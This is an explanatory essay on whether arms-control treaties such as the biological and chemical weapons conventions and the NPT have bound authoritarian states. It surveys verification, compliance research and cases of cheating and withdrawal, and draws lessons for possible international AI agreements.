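# Can AI agreements bind authoritarian states? Lessons from the ban on biological weapons and other arms-control treaties

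## What would it mean to bind a state by treaty?

An arms-control treaty is a written agreement, binding under international law, in which states limit or give up certain weapons. Governments have made such agreements for two centuries, often with governments they distrusted, and researchers and officials now propose similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Critics object that authoritarian states, China above all, would either refuse to sign or sign and cheat. An authoritarian state is one where voters cannot remove the rulers through free elections, and independent courts and media do not check the rulers' power. Critics cite the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, but secretly kept making biological weapons. Supporters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, under which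 Russia destroyed the stockpile it had declared while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched.

The objection treats three questions as one: whether a state will join, whether it will comply, and whether others would know if it did not. The answers often differ. North Korea has never joined the CWC, so any chemical weapons it holds do not breach that treaty. Iran joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and then hid part of its nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in violation only after an opposition group exposed the work in 2002. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, in August 2022 and suspended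 its participation six months later, yet both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Russia may well have done so, but the United States had lost much of its ability to confirm it.

A measure that addresses one problem can make another worse, so it matters which problem a proposal is meant to solve. Tougher inspections, for example, make cheating easier to catch but a secretive government less likely to join.

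### From signature to exit

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "charter" can be a treaty. The parties must carry out the treaty in good faith and may not use their own domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

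A political commitment, by contrast, is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring, and the other side agreed to lift sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran at first kept to the deal, as IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Political commitments still matter enough that governments explicitly reject them. At a 2025 meeting on a voluntary framework for managing ammunition, Russia said it did not accept "any political or, even more so, legal obligations" under the framework.

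Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not establish a state's consent to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A signatory that ratifies becomes a state party once the treaty is in force. In the United States, ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The leaders of a one-party state face no comparable hurdle, so they can ratify more easily, but outsiders learn less about domestic support when they do.

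A treaty then needs enough ratifications to enter into force, and the drafters choose how many. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a convention on AI that it describes as the first binding international treaty in the field. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from the organisation's own members. A threshold that low allows a treaty to take effect without the states that matter most. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. The European Union had ratified a month earlier, while the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Canada, Japan and Israel that June as having only signed. Negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty instead required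 ratification by 44 named states, which allows any one of them to stop the treaty from entering into force. It has never done so, and the United States and China are among the named states that have signed but not ratified.

States can also join a treaty without accepting all of it. A joining state can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies part of the treaty for itself. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Many governments joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they were promising only not to use such weapons first. The CWC later ruled out reservations to its articles.

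Most arms-control treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The NPT's clause requires three months' notice, and North Korea invoked it when it announced its departure in 2003. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Lawful withdrawal can do the same damage as cheating, and a notice period helps the remaining parties only if they can respond before it runs out.

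If a state stays in a treaty and commits a serious breach, the law of treaties mostly allows the other parties to stop complying too. They may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party especially affected by the breach may suspend it towards the offender. This does little to deter a government that wanted to be free of the treaty anyway. A treaty is therefore binding in the sense that a breach is unlawful and the offender is legally responsible for it. Any further consequences depend on what other governments do.

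### One objection is enough

Negotiators have to adopt a text before any state can sign it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another rule. In disarmament they usually choose consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper published by the UN's disarmament office, describes consensus as the absence of formal objection. This is looser than unanimity, since a government can dislike parts of a text and stay silent, but a single government can still block a text by objecting. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by this rule, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

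In November 2026, at another Geneva forum, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were deciding whether to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a campaign coalition's count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at 2 a.m. on Saturday, during the last night of talks, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed. Løvold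 writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the parties agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules.

Russia objected most visibly that night, but the United States also opposed a treaty mandate and preferred voluntary norms. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the consensus rule lets governments hide behind the one delegation that objects. Democracies block agreements too. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) records that the NPT's five-yearly review has now ended three times in a row without an agreed document. The United States would not support the 2015 draft because of its terms for a Middle East conference, and Russia broke consensus in 2022 over wording on Ukraine. In 2026 the disputes involved a handful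 of states, including Iran and the United States (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

Supporters of a blocked text can take it elsewhere. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its backers took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A coalition frustrated with consensus talks negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions separately, under rules that allowed voting, and 111 states signed it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same route for autonomous weapons because a norm can damage the reputation even of states outside it. The paper also concedes that the United States, Russia and China never signed the cluster munitions ban, and that Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons.

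States can adopt a treaty's text by vote, but the treaty binds only those that join it. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that broad majorities may be enough for humanitarian rules, whereas measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. Limits on the most capable AI look much more like the nuclear case. A treaty without the few states whose companies can build such systems would mostly restrain countries that were not going to build them.

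### Ways of checking

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their degree of oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. This count gives a minor border pact the same weight as the CWC, so it is a poor measure of how much of the world's weaponry goes unmonitored. The change over time is more informative. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START lapsed in February 2026 without a successor.

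The least intrusive tools are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and similar ways of monitoring without a visit. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range arsenals, the two sides relied mainly on satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Satellite images let a state count missile silos and spot new buildings, but they don't show what people do inside or why. This matters under the BWC because the legality of work with a pathogen depends on its purpose. Intelligence can also be hard to use as evidence, because a government may be unable to show others what it knows without revealing how it found out.

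Declarations are a state's own reports of the facilities, stocks or activities that a treaty covers. CWC members declare their weapons, former production plants and past transfers, as well as civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. A state can leave things out of its declaration, but the declaration still gives everyone a fixed list to check. A single undeclared warehouse is then a violation in itself, however the government explains its contents.

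Routine inspections check what a state has declared. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* provides for initial visits to verify the declarations, then systematic verification while the state destroys its stocks. Inspectors can establish with some confidence that a declared site matches its declaration. But on routine inspections they visit only declared sites, and a government that wants to hide weapons will have put them elsewhere.

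Continuous monitoring keeps inspectors at a site permanently. START gave each side this right at certain facilities of the other, where its staff could examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile or another item that the treaty limited. Such monitoring shows what leaves the monitored site but nothing about a second factory. It also depends on the objects being hard to hide. A long-range missile is too large to carry out unnoticed, but a vial of bacteria or a drive holding an AI model would fit in a coat pocket.

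A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state party requests because it suspects another of a violation. CWC members may request one at any location under another member's control, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues put the notice at 12 hours, and the suspected state cannot refuse. That state keeps some protection through "managed access", a set of rules for shielding secrets unrelated to the treaty, because access that proves compliance can also expose things a rival could exploit. Of all these tools, only the challenge inspection takes inspectors to a hidden site, but someone must first know where to send them, and a clean result clears only that site on that day.

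In practice, the first lead has often come from people. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work. Authoritarian governments silence insiders more effectively than democracies do, so the formal tools are more necessary in the same countries whose governments resist them.

Wan and colleagues argue that durable verification came when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to find out about it. This explains the verified treaties of the late Cold War better than trust does, though the same essay also attributes them to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Vulnerability seems the more important of the two. Washington and Moscow posted inspectors at each other's missile plants because they did not trust each other, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that New START could do without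 permanent inspectors partly because trust had grown.

### Which states, and which AI

Political scientists usually sort authoritarian governments by who holds power. Under one-party rule, the party controls appointments and policy and can outlast its leaders. Under military rule, officers govern as a group. Under personalist rule, one individual dominates the party, the army and the courts, so no institution can restrain him. Hereditary monarchies are a fourth type, and real governments mix these types. The differences affect whether a treaty promise survives the leader who made it, and whether anyone at home can object if that leader decides to break it.

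China is a one-party state that has become more personalist under Xi Jinping. It matters most for AI because no other authoritarian state has companies training models close to the best in the world, and because it is building its own chip industry, which weakens any attempt to restrain it by cutting off supplies. It is also the government Washington has held direct talks with on AI, starting in Geneva in 2024. Russia, a personalist regime, has far less AI capacity but has a vast nuclear arsenal and a veto in the UN Security Council. Iran's elected officials serve under an unelected clerical leadership, and one family rules North Korea through a party. The practical worry with both countries is less that they will build rivals to the leading models than that they will use models others have built. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies that want to host large data centres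 running on American chips, which gives the supplier leverage that nobody has over Beijing.

Three technical terms recur in proposals for AI treaties. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run AI. Developers measure the total used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, so today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Once copies are in circulation, no government can recall them, and inspections of data centres would come too late to contain them.

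### A state's own programme and everyone else's

A treaty can require a state to have no weapons programme of its own and to stop companies, laboratories and individuals on its territory from doing what it has renounced. The BWC imposes both duties, and the CWC also requires its members to pass national laws that extend the ban to private persons. A government acting in good faith can give up its own programme and still fail to police others. Japan had no chemical weapons programme in 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo sect released home-made sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway.

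Most AI agreements would mainly require states to police companies, since companies build the leading models. The Council of Europe's convention already obliges its parties to address risks from private actors. When the European Union ratified it, it attached a declaration on how it would apply that duty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In China, the duty to police companies is harder to separate from the state's duty to comply itself. Beijing has strong means of making its companies obey, but it could also let a nominally private company do what the state had promised not to. Foreign governments that discovered a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre would have to find out who ordered it before they could tell whether the state had failed to police a company or had deliberately broken the agreement.

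## Do authoritarian governments keep the treaties they sign?

Nobody knows how often states keep their treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin is often quoted as saying that nearly every nation keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out in *On Compliance* that no one seemed to have offered evidence for this, and that it would be hard to collect. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

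Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought it sensible to assume that states tend to comply with treaties. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they bargain over the text first. Afterwards, following the rule is the easy option for busy officials, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has to persuade colleagues. On this view, when a state falls short, the usual cause is a vague clause, a lack of money or skill, or an unforeseen change. Talking and helping then work better than punishment, which is costly and hard to organise.

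Much of this reasoning depends on how ministries behave, so it may not apply to dictatorships. Chayes and Chayes believed that the Soviet government prepared its arms-control positions in much the same way as the American one, though with stricter limits on what agencies could tell each other. Those limits matter because diplomats can't object to a weapons programme they don't know about.

### Easy promises and hard ones

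Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but doubted that this proved much, because governments choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They gave the example of a school-board member who sees that two orchestras both make few mistakes, though one has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestra may have switched to easier music. The better measure is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

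Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and a simple model of two states cutting tariffs shows why. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and *B* what the treaty is worth to it in each period. If a breach makes the other side suspend the treaty for *T* periods, and each state values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one, cheating does not pay as long as

*G* ≤ *B* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

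Both *G* and *B* grow as the treaty gets deeper, but *G* grows faster. In the worked example, where each side would charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even a permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The early nuclear treaties look shallow by this standard. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side's nuclear arsenal to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and START I were deeper, and START I cut warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count even these, because the Soviet system, which would otherwise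 have kept building weapons, was collapsing. Their doubt is less convincing for the INF Treaty, since Mikhail Gorbachev signed it when the Communist Party still had a legal monopoly on power, and his government began destroying its missiles the next year.

The model does not depend on whether a government is a democracy. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, was among the most ambitious arms-control agreements of its time, and several kinds of government broke it. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Fascist Italy and imperial Japan each built a cruiser about 20 per cent bigger than announced. The violations were far from equally serious, since the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues quote, found that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". But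 for any kind of government, its record on easy treaties is a poor guide to what it will do under a hard one.

### Who can punish a dictator

One reason to expect regimes to differ comes from the political scientist James Fearon's 1994 work on threats in military crises. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may face punishment at home, which Fearon called an "audience cost". Foreign governments know this, so they take the threat more seriously. Many scholars inferred that democracies' threats are more credible, since voters can remove a leader more easily than the subjects of a dictatorship can. The same reasoning would make democracies' promises more credible too.

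Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, objected that a dictator's audience need not be the public. It can be generals or party bosses, provided that they disapprove of backing down, they can organise against the leader without his spies stopping them, and foreigners can see that they have this power. For example, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. Weeks found that in military disputes most kinds of autocracy signalled their resolve about as well as democracies did. Personalist rulers were the main exception, because they control the police and appointments and can stop a plot before it forms.

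Treaties, unlike public threats, can be broken in secret, and insiders are unlikely to punish a leader for a secret breach they approved themselves. A strong party elite may therefore deter a ruler from publicly abandoning an agreement it values, but it offers little protection against a hidden weapons factory. Voters in a democracy don't guarantee that a leader will keep an agreement either. Donald Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, won, and then withdrew the United States from it.

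*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) examined whether some types of dictatorship are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Most earlier studies had compared democracies with all other governments and found little difference. Way and Weeks instead scored dictatorships on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the politburo simply approved the leader's decisions. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this scale, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. According to one list of nuclear programmes, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years in power between 1946 and 2009, compared with 2.7 per cent for all other regimes. According to a second list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. After adjustment for neighbours, military resources and wealth, the odds of pursuit were about five or six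 times as high for personalist regimes.

Some of this gap exists because slow programmes add more years to the count. Libya's ran from 1970 to 2003 without producing a bomb. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In the simplest version of that test, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start one in a given year, but the estimate is uncertain because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 programme starts. The published article, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), reaches the same conclusion. It argues that personalist rulers see the bomb as protection for their regimes and face fewer people who can stop them.

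The study measures whether governments sought nuclear weapons, not whether they broke treaties. It counts a country that never joined the NPT, or that started seeking the weapons before the treaty existed, the same as one that cheated. The measure is still relevant because a deep treaty is meant to restrain governments that want what it bans. The draft also cites research by Nicholas Miller and Scott Sagan finding that democracies' commitments to the NPT have been more durable. Personalist rule has also spread, from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington security think tank.

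### Signing what they meant to do anyway

Members of a treaty may behave better than non-members because the treaty restrains them, or because the states that join are those that would have behaved well anyway. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Those who take it differ from the others to begin with, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the drug's effect.

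Jana von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule imposed restrictions in about a quarter of their years, compared with about three-quarters for countries that had not. Much of the improvement came before signature, with the share of future signatories imposing restrictions falling from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. In those last few years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. After correcting for unmeasured motives, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein found that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

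Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also thought von Stein's statistical method relied on overly strong assumptions. Using matching, which compares signatories with similar non-signatories, they again found a large effect, close to the one Simmons had reported in the study von Stein was criticising. The dispute is partly about which model to trust, and more data of the same kind won't settle it.

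The currency rule is also an extreme case of screening, because the IMF discouraged governments from signing until they had removed most of their restrictions. But the CWC admitted states that held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them a timetable for destroying the stockpiles. Arms treaties probably admit more states that still have something to give up.

The most careful attempt to measure the NPT's effect is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, described in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was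 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. A hidden factor would have to be large to reverse this nearly sixfold difference.

Such a factor is easy to imagine, however, because governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed or no significant results. CSIS also describes a kind of member that can't be identified from these statistics: a country whose old leaders joined sincerely and whose new leaders wish they hadn't. Inspectors are already in place by then, and expelling them would reveal the new leaders' plans. If a treaty does constrain authoritarian states, this is a likely way, because it doesn't require the current ruler to believe in the treaty.

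### Missiles, with and without inspectors

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991, the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 of theirs. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk needed watching because it still made a permitted long-range missile, parts of which closely resembled those of the banned SS-20. Accepting foreign inspectors at the gate of such a factory was a remarkable concession for a closed state, and the arrangement continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

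Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a state test some missiles from a fixed launcher on land if they were not meant for ground-based use. According to American intelligence, Russia developed a mobile missile with a prohibited range by testing the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia said that the missile could not fly that far, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding, but no inspectors had the right to check it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile about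 two weeks later.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, stayed in force despite a Soviet violation and ended when the United States lawfully withdrew. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, because he wanted defences against states such as North Korea, and the treaty ended the following June. The next day, Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with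 multiple warheads but had never entered into force.

Inspections under New START had stopped long before the treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended the last limits on the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. The two governments had already used the single extension that the treaty allowed. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one more year, but Donald Trump let them lapse. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* records that Trump did not take up the offer and said he would seek a broader arrangement that included China. Putin's offer would have kept the limits without restoring inspections, so its value to the United States was open to question.

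### Chemical weapons in Russia and Syria

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and finished destroying it in September 2017, more than five years late. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and took until July 2023. Chayes and Chayes would predict these delays. Destroying nerve agent safely is slow and expensive, and local communities in the United States objected to incineration. Neither government hid the weapons it failed to destroy on time.

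Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed. A similar poison nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of agent in both cases. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement, and Russia has never declared a Novichok programme. Depth explains this combination well. The old stockpile was dangerous to store and of little military use, and foreign governments helped to pay for its destruction. Moscow had little reason to keep it, while a few grams of an undeclared poison had a use. CWC members voted Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection in Russia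 or any other country.

Syria joined the CWC under threat of force. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb government forces. Within weeks, Bashar al-Assad accepted the treaty under a US-Russian plan. His government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014, during a civil war. The OPCW also supervised the destruction of the declared production sites. By tonnage, this may be the fastest disarmament by any dictatorship.

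OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. Government forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns from 2014 and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. When a joint UN-OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate. CWC members then voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name the perpetrators itself, and its investigators attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. The members did not formally penalise Syria until April 2021, when they suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been connected with chemical weapons.

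The inspectors did find many of the discrepancies, and the chemicals that left the country could not kill anyone. But Assad promised to disarm because he wanted to avoid an American attack. He gave up the chemicals that others could weigh and ship, and once the immediate threat had passed, he went on using what remained. Expelling Syria from committees was never likely to change his mind.

### North Korea and Iran

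According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the NPT in fifty years, and no country has successfully produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea joined in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to visit two suspicious sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect.

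Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The other parties never formally agreed on whether it had left. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the NPT still did its job, since the inspectors exposed the violation and left enforcement to governments. That is fair to the inspectors, but it also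 means that even good detection won't stop a ruler who is prepared to be caught and sanctioned.

Iran had a hidden nuclear programme before it agreed to the 2015 deal, which capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, and limited the stockpile to 300 kilograms. Iran was still within these limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the deal did too little about the nuclear programme and left out Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. These objections were to the deal's terms and were not evidence of a breach. Iran openly exceeded the limits from 2019, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate inspection obligations under the NPT, and Israel attacked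 Iran the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later, and a second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026.

HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, argues that nuclear agreements reward governments that build weapons and endanger those that give them up. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its soil and in 1994 received assurances of its territorial integrity from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its assurance twenty years later. The Arms Control Association's *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* describes how Libya revealed its secret programme in December 2003, after months of talks with Britain and the United States. In 2011 rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi during an uprising that NATO supported from the air. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* noted that two dictators who had ended nuclear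 programmes, Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein, lost both power and their lives within a decade.

Libya's programme was years away from a weapon, so keeping it might not have saved Gaddafi. But North Korea's rulers, who cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left it, remain in power, and no one has invaded. For the personalist leaders Way and Weeks describe, whose main concern is their own survival, the comparison is a strong reason to give up nothing unless the other side's promises will last. American promises are harder to rely on because presidents have withdrawn from agreements their predecessors made.

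Democracies have also had lapses under the NPT. Knox and Squassoni (2021) list unreported activities in South Korea and Egypt beside the secret programmes of Iraq and Iran. South Korea, already a democracy by 2000, admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium that year. The IAEA's board expressed concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The quantities were far smaller than Iran's, and South Korea had disclosed the work itself, but being an American ally also helped. A larger complaint is about disarmament, which the nuclear powers promised to pursue as part of the treaty's central bargain. Carnegie Endowment (2005) reported that many states without nuclear weapons believed the nuclear states, including the United States, had not kept that promise. The obligation is vague enough for every nuclear power to claim that it has complied.

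### Whether secrecy pays

Any agreement between an open and a closed society is unequal from the start, because the open side's compliance is easier to check even without inspectors. A Russian or Chinese analyst can read American budgets, court filings and newspapers, and can expect some disgruntled official to talk to a reporter. An American analyst can learn far less about Russia or China this way. This helps to explain why democracies usually ask for inspectors and closed states usually resist them.

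Democracies can also keep weapons secrets, and they punish people who reveal them. Israel, which never joined the NPT, imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its nuclear programme to a British newspaper. Secrets get out of closed societies too, through insiders and foreign spies. Defectors helped to expose both the Iraqi and the Soviet biological programmes. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote publicly about the Novichok work in 1992 and went to jail for a time. In 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took much of the archive of Iran's past weapons research.

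In practice, secrecy has mostly delayed exposure. By the American account, Russia began testing the 9M729 in 2008, six years before the United States publicly accused it. Iran's hidden nuclear work went on for several years before it was exposed in 2002. Such delays may be tolerable for slow programmes, because a government that learns of an unfinished bomb project can still act. They look worse for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a breach that stayed hidden for as long as the 9M729 tests could span several generations of models.

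These delays are known only for cheating that somebody discovered. Studies and lists leave out programmes that have stayed secret, which are more likely to be in countries where insiders fear to speak. The known cases therefore probably understate how much cheating an authoritarian government can get away with, though nobody can say by how much.

Governments also don't always respond to the violations they discover. American officials missed most of Japan's naval violations between the wars, and according to Kaufman, domestic politics kept them from responding to some they knew about. Russia's veto shielded Assad after investigators had named his government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, and propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically. No government would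 then have to make an accusation, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to the inspectors' findings.

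## Who broke the ban on biological weapons, and how were they found out?

At least two states, the Soviet Union and South Africa, ran secret biological weapons programmes after ratifying the BWC. Iraq ran one after signing the treaty but before ratifying it. Outsiders learned of the three programmes in different ways. In 2003 the United States and its allies went to war partly over an Iraqi programme that no longer existed.

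### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I, each state party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war. It does not mention research or use. The Geneva Protocol already banned use, and the parties declared in 1996 that the BWC in effect bans it too.

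Lawyers call the rule on agents the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings from Geneva, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the rule forbids everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The drafters therefore didn't need to list banned germs, and the treaty covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons plant, so an inspector who finds it learns very little until somebody explains what it is for.

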